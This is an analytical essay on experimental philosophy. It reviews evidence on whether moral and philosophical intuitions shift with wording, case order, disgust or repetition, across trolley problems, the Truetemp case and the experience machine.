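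Some researchers doubt that the two wordings of the disease problem mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first wording than in the second, so it is sensible to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data count against this as a full explanation. Their participants judged two disasters, one worded in terms of saving and the other in terms of dying. Answers to the second disaster were closer to an even split than answers to the first, as though the first had influenced them. If people were only reading the numbers as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect on both.

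### How many people would change their answer

In most of these experiments, each person sees only one version. The results therefore show how far the wording or order shifted a group's answers, but not how many individuals would have answered differently to another version.

Let p be the share of people who would approve of an action under one wording, and q the share who would approve under the other. Some people, a share u, would approve only under the first wording, and others, a share w, only under the second. Everybody else would give the same answer both times. Then

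p − q = u − w

but the share of people who would change their answer is u + w. People who would change in opposite directions cancel out in the group result and still count as people who would change. The difference between the groups is therefore the smallest possible share. The largest is p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is less. Applied to the order experiments, this gives very wide limits:

| | Approval in one order | Approval in the other | Fewest who would change | Most who could change |
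|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (Lanteri) | 94% | 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Switch (Wiegmann) | 68% | 32% | 36% | 100% |
| Footbridge (Lanteri) | 46% | 48% | 2% | 94% |

A stable average is weak evidence that individuals' answers are stable, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. This happened to a substantial degree among the students in Lemli and Landy's study. It is implausible, however, that 94% of people reverse their verdict on Footbridge in almost equal numbers each way.

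The number matters because of an argument that the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made in 2008. He argued that if irrelevant details of presentation change people's moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable, and nobody is entitled to rely on one without independent support. He gave a belief with a 45% chance of error as an example of one that is clearly too unreliable to trust.

Demaree-Cotton replied that he had never worked out how often presentation changes a person's answer. She took each published effect of order or wording on a moral judgment and subtracted one group's percentage from the other's. In the used-car case, the percentages were 88 and 66, so there was a 22% chance that a person would have answered differently in the other order. The average across all the significant effects was about 20%, so a person picked at random had about an 80% chance of giving the same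 answer either way. She thought this was probably high enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it. She added that experimenters had picked dilemmas on which people were likely to waver, and that ordinary moral convictions were probably steadier.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reject this calculation. They say that Demaree-Cotton missed many published studies, and that a difference between groups is not the probability that the presentation determines a randomly chosen person's answer. They are right about the second point. Subtracting the percentages gives that probability only if nobody would change their answer against the overall trend, and otherwise the result is too low. But Demaree-Cotton left out the experiments that found no significant effect, which raised her average. The 20% is best read as a rough minimum for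 the kinds of cases in which researchers had found an effect.

She also noted that the 20% average could mean that everybody's answer depends on the presentation a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always swayed and the rest never are. She suspected something in between, but the studies could not show whether she was right. Real situations, she added, may also contain several influences at once. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of changing an answer, the chance that none of them would change it would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Nobody had tested whether such influences combine in this way.

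James Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people mostly keep the same verdict, the wording can still change how strongly they hold it. A count of people who switched sides leaves out a drop from "definitely acceptable" to "just about acceptable", which would matter to someone weighing that intuition against a principle.

Some studies give both versions of a dilemma to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, though not of moral judgment in general. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues used this design, and their effect sizes are not directly comparable with those of the rest.

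Someone who is asked about both versions of a dilemma may recognise the second and repeat their earlier answer to look consistent, which would make the effect seem smaller than it is. People also change their answers when the wording stays almost the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) repeated a set of dilemmas after about a week, changing only the characters' names, and 10% of participants reversed their verdict on Footbridge and 20% on another case. Some of the people who switch between two wordings would therefore have switched anyway, and researchers need to subtract them to estimate the effect of the wording.

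### Order and wording effects among philosophers

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Philosophers could reasonably answer that a moral philosopher's intuitions about moral cases should be better than a layperson's, just as a physicist's hunches about physics are. This is known as the expertise defence. Kauppinen describes the relevant skill as a knack for understanding what a case stipulates, ignoring its incidental details and applying concepts such as permissibility correctly. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues have questioned whether philosophers could acquire this skill, because experts in other fields improve by finding out when they are wrong, and philosophers never find out whether their judgment about a trolley case was correct.

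Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the defence on 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia. Participants judged pairs of cases in different orders. Some pairs were trolley problems. Others contrasted harming someone with failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus not offering your own. A third kind involved moral luck, where two people do the same thing, such as driving drunk, but only one kills somebody.

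The order effects were about the same size in all three groups. Among the philosophers, 54% rated diverting the trolley and pushing the man as equally bad when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Footbridge came first. The order affected even philosophers with doctorates and a background in ethics. In the drowning case, 38% of them rated the two acts equally if they read about the snatching first, but only 17% did if they read about the failure to help first.

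Participants then said whether they accepted some general principles, including a version of the doctrine of double effect according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first accepted this principle, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first, even though both groups had by then judged the same cases. The philosophers seemed to adopt whichever principle made sense of the verdicts they had just given, and those verdicts depended partly on the order of the cases.

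Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, in 2015, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either pushing a hiker into the path of a boxcar or dropping someone in front of it through a trapdoor. Half of the participants were asked to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the story. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

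The figures below are the shares of participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments who rated the two cases as equally bad. Those for philosophers who received the instructions come from Kauppinen.

| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 | 54% | 73% |
| All participants, pushing and Switch, 2015 | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, trapdoor and Switch, 2015 | 46% | 70% |
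| Philosophers told to reflect, 2015 | 23% | 39% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, 2015 | 26% | 56% |

The instructions made people more likely to see a difference between the two cases, but they didn't reduce the order effect. Neither did training in philosophy. Before the experiment, 77% of the philosophers were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had a stable opinion about them, and 20% regarded themselves as experts. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. The ethics professors showed a larger one, though there were only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance. The groups of self-described experts were also so small that the experiment might have missed a moderate advantage.

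Wording had an even stronger influence. Participants chose between programmes for responding to a disease or a nuclear accident, modelled on those of Tversky and Kahneman. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Participants who considered themselves experts on framing effects were no less affected than the others.

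One of the most striking findings from 2012 did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed the principle about killing as a means at almost the same rate whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). There was a hint of a related effect, in that philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case were more likely than those who had judged the pushing case to say that it is morally better to harm someone in person than from a distance (32% versus 22%). Still, the evidence that order shifts philosophers' verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it shifts their principles.

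Another supposed bias, judging a dilemma differently when it is about "you" than when it is about someone else, is more doubtful. In 2013, Tobia and colleagues asked whether someone is obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among philosophers, 36% said yes when the person was "you" and 9% when he was called Jim. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes for "you" and 53% for Jim. Demaree-Cotton questioned whether this was a bias, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

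In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five effects, including one from the same contrast, and concluded that this effect probably doesn't exist in either group. Another of their scenarios, Focus, is a trolley problem in which Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers, but a fisherman is in its path. One version of the question said that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", and the other mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the swimmers' rescue.

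Taken together, the five manipulations influenced both groups, and the philosophers' smaller average effect was not significantly different from that of the laypeople. The individual effects were less uniform:

| | Philosophers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | clear effect | clear effect |
| Saving or killing (Focus) | no clear effect | clear effect |
| Mental accounting | weak evidence | weak evidence |
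| Adding a decoy option | weak evidence | weak evidence |
| "You" or another person | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Horvath and Wiegmann took the result for Focus as a genuine advantage for philosophers. But in a discussion of the study, Wiegmann told Schwitzgebel that it would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of effects tested, though he expected it to replicate. Even if it does, nobody could have predicted by reflection alone that philosophers would resist the effect of wording in the shark case but not in the disease problem.

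### The expertise defence after the experiments

Kauppinen accepts that these findings are a reason for concern, but he thinks the studies measure the wrong thing. When Thomson introduced her version of Switch, her readers were already considering a specific proposal, that it is always wrong to do harm but acceptable to allow it. They knew why someone might believe this and what other cases it was supposed to explain. A survey presents the same story without this background. Kauppinen thinks philosophers cannot use their skill in these conditions, just as chemists cannot learn anything by mixing substances with no idea of what might happen. He adds that an anonymous questionnaire puts nobody's reputation at risk, and admits that he would be inclined to rush through one himself.

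Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some philosophers to reflect and to consider arguments and alternative cases, which supplied part of the missing context. These philosophers did not rush, but they had no theory to test, so the experiment answers Kauppinen only in part. The 40% who reported a stable opinion are harder for him to explain, because someone who settled their view of Switch years ago should be able to recall it without a seminar discussion.

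The philosophers may have had settled views on a different question from the one they were asked. Philosophers argue about whether it is permissible to divert the trolley, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad it is on a seven-point scale. As Kauppinen notes, a person can think that two acts are both impermissible and that one is worse than the other. A philosopher might therefore have a firm view on permissibility and still improvise a rating.

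That explanation doesn't cover an experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer, which Kauppinen also describes. They asked professional ethicists whether it was acceptable to push the man in a version of Footbridge with nine people in danger. The ethicists also considered an extended version with six options. Besides pushing one person or doing nothing, the agent could, for instance, drop two people through a trapdoor or redirect another train and kill four. When Footbridge came first, 32% of the ethicists found pushing acceptable, compared with 55% when it came after the extended version. Judgments about Footbridge had hardly changed when it followed Switch, so their stability seems to depend on which case comes before it.

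Restoring the context also has a drawback. Regina Rini pointed out to Kauppinen that philosophers who have a theory in mind are best placed to understand a case, but also most likely to see in it what their theory requires. Kauppinen agrees, and suggests that this may be one reason philosophical disagreements last so long. He is not convinced that any experiment could test for the expertise he has in mind. He trusts Frances Kamm and Jeff McMahan as experts because he has read their books, and otherwise recommends peer review. That may be a sensible way to choose whom to trust, but it provides no result that could count against the expertise defence.

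His other reply is that philosophers revise their first intuitions. They discard those that conflict with a well-supported principle, change their minds under criticism and defer to people who know the subject better, so an order effect on an initial intuition may not persist into the published article. Experiments cited by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong show that people can revise moral judgments in this way. Participants changed their minds after reading a good counterargument, or after noticing that a verdict clashed with a principle they held.

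These experiments do not settle whether revision removes the influence of order. If the 2012 finding about principles had held up, it would have been a serious problem for Kauppinen, because philosophers would have been correcting their intuitions with principles that the same arbitrary order had already shaped. The finding did not reappear in 2015, so his reply still stands. But it has not been confirmed, because even the experiments that gave philosophers the most time to revise a verdict only let them spend as many minutes as they chose on a web page, with nobody to disagree with them.

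## Thought experiments on knowledge, identity and experience, and what replicated

Experiments that test for the order effect on Switch consistently find it. In the 2000s, it seemed to be one of many similar effects. Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study the intuitions that philosophers rely on, reported that judgments about knowledge also depended on the previous case. Psychologists reported that a bad smell in the room could change people's moral judgments. Later researchers repeated many of these experiments with more participants and did not find a good number of the effects.

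### The Truetemp case

In 1990, the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man called Mr. Truetemp. A surgeon has put a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the reading. He doesn't know the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Does he know that it is 104 degrees?

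Lehrer thought Mr. Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, and he used the case to argue against reliabilism, the view that a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and the belief comes from a sufficiently reliable process. Mr. Truetemp's belief meets all these conditions, so if he doesn't know the temperature, reliabilism is wrong.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, tested whether people's answers depend on what they have just read. In their version, a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles, so that he is always right when he estimates the temperature. Some students first read about Karen, a chemistry professor who has learned from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners makes a poisonous gas. She clearly knows this. Others first read about Dave, who sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin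 will land heads and is right about half the time. Dave clearly doesn't know how the coin will land, even when he guesses correctly. The students then rated the claim that Charles knows the temperature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Case read just before | Average agreement that Charles knows |
|---|---|
| Karen, who knows | 2.4 |
| None | 2.8 |
| Dave, who doesn't know | 3.2 |

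Charles seemed less knowledgeable beside Karen and more knowledgeable beside Dave. Swain and colleagues suspected that Lehrer had unknowingly benefited from this contrast, because his book discusses clear examples of knowledge, such as perception and mathematics, just before it introduces Mr. Truetemp.

The study's statistical evidence was weak. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, points out that the p-values were 0.048, 0.043 and 0.054, all very close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and that results like these seldom replicate. He had found the study completely convincing when he first read it, because it seemed natural that people facing a confusing question for the first time would be swayed by whatever was already on their minds.

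Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) appeared to confirm the effect. Wright asked participants for a yes or no instead of a rating. In her first experiment, 55% said that Charles knew the temperature if they had just read about Dave, compared with 40% if they had just read about Karen. The figure was 26% after another well-known case, in which a woman sees a real barn in an area where a film crew has put up many fake ones. In the second experiment, which used a version of the story close to Lehrer's own, 84% said yes after a clear case of non-knowledge and 57% after a clear case of knowledge. Wright was less pessimistic than Swain and colleagues, because she also found that people are partly aware of which of their judgments are stable.

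Adrian Ziółkowski then tried to reproduce the original effect in three experiments, one of them in Polish, but did not find it in any of them (*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, 2019). When Knobe combined the data, reading about Dave first made a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significant.

### Three larger replications

Ziółkowski's samples might still have been too small to detect a modest effect, and he had not repeated Wright's experiments. He and several colleagues therefore ran three much larger studies, published in 2023. They recruited native English speakers online, announced their predictions and sample sizes in advance, and excluded people who failed a comprehension check or had studied philosophy.

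| Case read just before | Rock story, rating from 1 to 5 (1,626 people) | Rock story, yes or no (740 people) | Lehrer's story, yes or no (555 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 39% yes | 61% yes |
| Clear knowledge | 3.47 | 41% yes | 65% yes |
| Clear non-knowledge | 3.53 | 57% yes | 68% yes |
| Fake barns | not tested | 52% yes | not tested |

Swain and colleagues had predicted that agreement would fall after a clear case of knowledge (Karen's) and rise after a clear case of non-knowledge (Dave's). On the rating scale, agreement fell by 0.14 points after Karen's case, a tenth of a standard deviation. This drop was barely significant even when tested only for a change in the predicted direction. Agreement also fell slightly after Dave's case, contrary to the prediction.

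Only the yes-or-no version of the rock story produced a large shift. Reading about Dave raised the share who said that Charles knew from 39% to 57%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance in a sample this large. Karen's case made almost no difference. The fake-barn case raised the figure to 52%, although in Wright's experiment the figure was lowest after that case.

In the last study, the researchers used Lehrer's text nearly word for word. Their clear case of knowledge was about a woman who has seen an apple on her kitchen counter. A slightly larger share of participants said yes after either type of case than with no earlier case, but neither difference was significant.

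The researchers concluded that the predicted pattern does not hold. A clear case of knowledge never lowered the answers more than trivially, so Lehrer does not appear to have accidentally influenced his readers. A clear case of non-knowledge raised the answers substantially in only one of the three studies. The researchers lean towards calling that result a fluke, but allow that the study using Lehrer's text may have missed a real effect, or that the effect may occur only with a particular story and answer format.

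The evidence supports their conclusion about clear cases of knowledge, but the other half of the prediction is less settled than they suggest. They designed the two yes-or-no studies to detect a shift of 15 percentage points, and the shift after Dave's case was about 18 points with the rock story and 8 with Lehrer's. Allowing for sampling error, the true shift could be from 8 to 28 points with the rock story and from −2 to 17 with Lehrer's, so a shift of about 10 points would fit both results. The rating study, with more than twice as many participants, shows no sign of such a shift, so a real effect would have to depend on how people give their answers.

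The answer format seems to matter even when no other story comes first. People who rated the claim that Charles knows gave it an average of 3.61, on the "agree" side of the scale, yet only 39% of those given a yes-or-no question about the same story said yes. Replacing the rock with the surgeon's device raised this to 61%, a larger change than putting any other story first produced. These comparisons are rough because each study recruited different people, but rewriting the story would still probably change the proportion who credit Charles with knowledge more than putting another story before it.

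### Starting life inside the experience machine

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give a person any experience they wanted. Someone plugged into it would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick asked whether the reader would plug in for life, and assumed that most would refuse. If so, people seem to care about something besides how their lives feel. That counts against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks routinely presented the thought experiment as a decisive refutation of hedonism.

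People may instead refuse to plug in because they dislike giving up the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for things as they are status quo bias. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in 2010. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. You then have to decide whether you would like to be unplugged.

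De Brigard asked participants to imagine they were living in an experience machine, and varied what they were told about their real lives. Of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 59% of those told only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known.

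The prison result is not very surprising, since a person can value reality and still not want to live in a prison cell. The Monaco result is more informative, because half of the participants chose to stay in the machine even though both a love of reality and a love of pleasure were reasons to leave it for a millionaire's life.

De Brigard's groups were small, with about 24 students in each, and he never asked anyone Nozick's original question. Weijers (2013) asked it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 84% of 79 students chose reality, compared with 13% in De Brigard's prison version. Weijers warned that differences between the two groups of students could account for some of the gap, though much of the rest presumably comes from the prison scenario.

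Reversing the story is also a flawed test because it still has a status quo, with the machine as the familiar option and reality as the new one. Weijers tried to make the two options equally familiar. In his version, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half of his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must choose one for the rest of his life. Of 77 students, 54.5% said the machine would be better for him.

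The share choosing the machine had risen from 16% to 54.5%, but Weijers had changed several things at once. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, a set of conference slides, breaks the difference into steps. Removing distractions from the story accounted for about 16 percentage points, deciding for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step directly removes the status quo, and the evidence for its effect is the weakest. In an early run it raised support for the machine from 48% to 60%, a borderline significant result, but Weijers found no clear difference when he repeated the comparison with new students.

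The tidying mattered because many people did not accept the terms of Nozick's story, and so answered a somewhat different question from the one he asked. About a third of those who refused to plug in gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk that the machine would malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had specified that everyone else could plug in too.

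Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, saw another problem with the Boris scenario. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could value reality for its own sake and still advise him to take the machine. The same trade-off would also explain why more people stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid life in Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 participants chose the real life for him.

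The encyclopedia dismisses this result because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Leaving out that option was a serious fault in the Moral Machine survey, but it did less damage here. Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in Rowland's version. Anyone who thinks reality might have even a little value should choose it, so the 90% majority doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

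Most of these answers are consistent if people value both pleasure and reality and respond to how much of each they are offered. This explains less well why half stayed in the machine rather than move to Monaco. Basil Smith suggested that they did not want to lose the people they knew and start again among strangers. His own experiments indicated that this reluctance had inflated the apparent status quo bias, though Weijers thinks some bias remains.

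The 2019 slides include a test of how much relationships matter. Among 140 Americans, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. Another group of 101 were told that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and could not be contacted, and 68% of this group thought it best to accept. Preferring to stay with people one loves is hardly a bias, but De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still favours an explanation based on status quo bias and risk aversion.

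When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The encyclopedia argues that the pill changes the question, not just the science-fiction details, because someone who takes it feels wonderful and still perceives the real world, whereas someone in the tank does not perceive it. Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the machine and found that their answers were also inconsistent, though slightly less so than laypeople's. The philosophers were about as likely as anyone else to ignore the terms of the story.

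### One operation described in two ways

Bernard Williams had used the same method in 1970 to show that a single story can support opposite conclusions about personal identity. Suppose a machine exchanges your memories and character with a stranger's, so that the person with the stranger's body now remembers your childhood. Before the exchange, you have to decide, on purely selfish grounds, which of the two resulting people will receive a large sum of money and which will be tortured. Most readers would give the money to the person with their memories, as if they expected to wake up in the other body.

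In Williams's second description, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that before the torture you will lose all your memories and then receive false ones that match the life of another living person. These additions don't seem to make the prospect less frightening, and many readers would still expect to feel the pain themselves. Yet the same things happen to your body in the first description.

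In 2010, Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno asked ordinary people about personal identity. When asked in general terms what someone needs to survive as the same person, participants tended to mention memories and other psychological features. When told about someone who would lose his memories before a painful procedure, they tended to say that he would still feel the pain, which conflicts with the first answer. Most participants who had considered both the case and the general question still said that psychological features were necessary.

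Williams's two descriptions differ in content as well as wording, so they are not a pure example of a framing effect. The second leaves out the person who wakes up in the other body with your memories. A reader who sees only that description has nobody else to identify with, and could reasonably change their verdict on learning the rest. Someone who reads both descriptions in full and still feels pulled in opposite directions has a deeper problem, because they already have all the facts of the case.

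### Disgust, hand-washing and extra reflection

Meanwhile, psychologists were testing whether readers' circumstances affected their moral judgments of the same story. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues showed participants a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man falls into a filthy toilet. Participants who then washed their hands judged moral wrongs less harshly than those who didn't. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for such a minor intervention. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2014, the difference was 0.01 standard deviations.

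A study of drinks also failed to replicate. In the original experiment, 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or disgustingly bitter, and those given the bitter drink made much harsher moral judgments than those given the sweet one. A replication with 1,137 people found a negligible difference in the opposite direction. Knobe also mentions experiments in which participants listened to people vomiting or sat in dirty work areas. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies of this type, with 5,102 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias.

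In many of these studies, the researchers confirmed that participants were disgusted, but the disgust didn't affect their verdicts on unrelated wrongs. Knobe objects to calling this research a failure, because it shows that moral judgments are steadier than almost everyone in the field expected, including him. He lists some of his own published findings among those that turned out to be false.

Prompting people to reflect more has also had little reliable effect on their judgments. In one experiment, participants who had just worked through trick questions gave more weight to saving the greatest number in moral dilemmas, but a replication with 729 people found no significant effect. Markus Kneer and colleagues tried forced delays, payment, requests for justification and a task meant to encourage analytical thinking, but none of these changed people's answers to any of four philosophical cases.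 Making it harder to think also had little influence. Joshua Greene and colleagues had participants watch a stream of numbers and press a button at every 5 while they judged dilemmas. This slowed some of their answers but did not change their judgments.

Experimental philosophy as a whole has replicated better than these examples suggest. Florian Cova and many collaborators repeated 40 of its studies and obtained the original result in about three quarters of them, whereas a similar project in psychology reproduced fewer than half of 100 studies. Knobe puts the success rate at 90% for the experiments that changed the text of a case or question. The failures are concentrated in experiments that kept the text the same and changed something else.

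### The scope of Knobe's stability thesis

Knobe's thesis is that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across situations and demographic groups. It is easy to misread this as a claim that people's answers hardly ever change. Replying to readers of Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, a blog post about the argument, he separated experiments that change the text from those that leave it exactly the same and change the external situation. He counts the previous case as part of the situation. Text changes can be divided further, because some alter the facts of the story and others only describe the same facts differently:

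| What changes | Examples | Does it reliably change answers? | Covered by the thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's content | Prison or Monaco, a rock or a surgeon | Often | No |
| The wording | Lives saved or lives lost | Clearly in the disease problem, less clearly elsewhere | No |
| The surroundings | Disgust, clean hands, the previous case | Rarely, with Switch as an exception | Yes |

It isn't a problem if people's answers reliably change when the content of a case changes. People stay in the experience machine when the alternative is prison but hesitate when it is a life in Monaco, and the difference reflects something about what they value. But when a change in wording alone reliably changes their answers, they are being inconsistent. The thesis doesn't make that inconsistency, which appears in the disease problem, any less troubling.

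Knobe is too optimistic in describing the order effect on Switch as extremely limited. He cites evidence that it does not appear even in some very similar trolley cases, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects in the drowning case, which has no trolley, and the ethicists who considered six options before Footbridge judged it differently from those who saw it first. The effects of disgust and hand-washing are a poor guide to how much a relevant comparison can change a judgment, because a smell has no bearing on whether a killing is wrong, whereas an earlier case about killing may bring to mind a principle that also applies to the next one.

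The evidence on demographic groups is stronger. An influential 2001 paper reported large cultural differences in judgments about knowledge, but later researchers have reproduced only one, between Americans and Indians. In a study of several cultures, people's descriptions of themselves differed greatly between cultures, with Westerners stressing their independence more, but their answers to a thought experiment about the nature of the self were much the same. Knobe does not extend his thesis to differences between individuals. For instance, people who do better on a test of reflective thinking are more likely to say that nobody could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything.

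Across that international free will study, 47% of participants said that free will was possible in such a universe and 53% said that it wasn't. Knobe's point is that this division appears in one culture after another. He found a similarly stable spread of answers in Ziółkowski's data on Truetemp, where some participants were sure that the man knew the temperature, some were sure that he didn't, and many were undecided, whichever case they had read first.

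The spread of answers in a group can stay stable while individuals change their answers, just as the average can in the order experiments. The 47% could come from people with settled views, or from people who each have a 47% chance of answering "yes" whenever they are asked. Knobe acknowledges that one person may have different intuitions about the same question on different occasions, which is consistent with his thesis. In nearly all of the experiments behind that thesis, each participant judged a given case only once.

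## Asking the same person the same question again

Asking the participants in the international free will study the same question again would show whether their views were settled. If they were, nobody would change their answer. If each person instead had a 47% chance of saying yes each time, about half would change their answer, because the chance of giving two different answers is 2 × 0.47 × 0.53, or about 50%. In either case, about 47% of the group would say yes both times the question was asked, though not necessarily the same people.

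### Three measures of stability

Psychologists usually report a test-retest correlation, written r, between people's answers on two occasions. It is 1 if plotting the second answers against the first gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. A reversal is a change from one side of the scale to the other, such as from "should" to "should not". The correlation and the number of reversals can suggest opposite conclusions about how stable the answers are, as these made-up ratings show, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral.

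| | First ratings | Second ratings | Correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Cal | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | Ben |
| Dee, Eve and Fay | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | −1 | nobody |

Ann, Ben and Cal each gave a rating two points higher the second time, so their first and second ratings correlate perfectly, even though Ben went from disapproval to approval. Dee, Eve and Fay all kept their verdicts, but their correlation is low because Dee went from the weakest approval to the strongest and Fay did the opposite. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether people kept their verdicts.

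Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most common answer when the same question is repeated. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, give the example of someone who sees the same two patients ten times, chooses the same one eight times, and so is 80% stable. With two options, stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 62% over ten repeats, because chance usually gives one side a small lead.

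If a person chooses patient A with a probability of 0.8, any two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A response stability of 80% therefore corresponds to a reversal rate of 32%, not 20%, so stability and reversal rates shouldn't be compared directly.

### The same dilemmas a week later

In 2017, Helzer and colleagues gave people five sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone has to sacrifice one thing of value, often a life, to save another. Participants said yes or no to each sacrifice, and some answered again at least eight days later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report a correlation of 0.66 between people's average answers in the two sessions.

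Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, which found the Footbridge reversals mentioned earlier, used six dilemmas about causing one death to save five others. After exclusions for inattention, the sample was 288 people who had rated all six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so an order effect can't explain the changes in their ratings.

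| Dilemma | Correlation | Changed rating at all | Reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

People who reversed their verdict moved 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so most of them were not just shifting slightly around the midpoint. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the neutral point. In all, about a quarter of the verdicts were different a week later.

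Transplant had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation. In the usual version of this case, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person and using the organs, and most people firmly reject doing so. When nearly everyone gives a similar rating, small changes in the ratings are enough to lower the correlation.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat their average correlation of 0.66 as a replication of Helzer's result, but the two numbers measure slightly different things because Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers before comparing the sessions. Averaging cancels some of the random error, so the individual answers in their study were probably less stable than 0.66 suggests.

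If these dilemmas have right answers, someone who says "should" one week and "should not" the next was wrong at least once. A reversal rate of 14% therefore means at least 7% of the verdicts were mistaken. That is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong once described as clearly too unreliable to trust, but the actual error rate could be higher, because people can also be wrong both times.

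Unlike Demaree-Cotton's data, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's can show whether instability is concentrated in a few people or spread across many, at least for reversals that happen with no change in presentation. In their experiment, 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, but only about 5% reversed three or more. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, about 60% would have reversed at least one and 4% three or more. The actual figures are close to these, so a careless minority can't be responsible for most of the instability.

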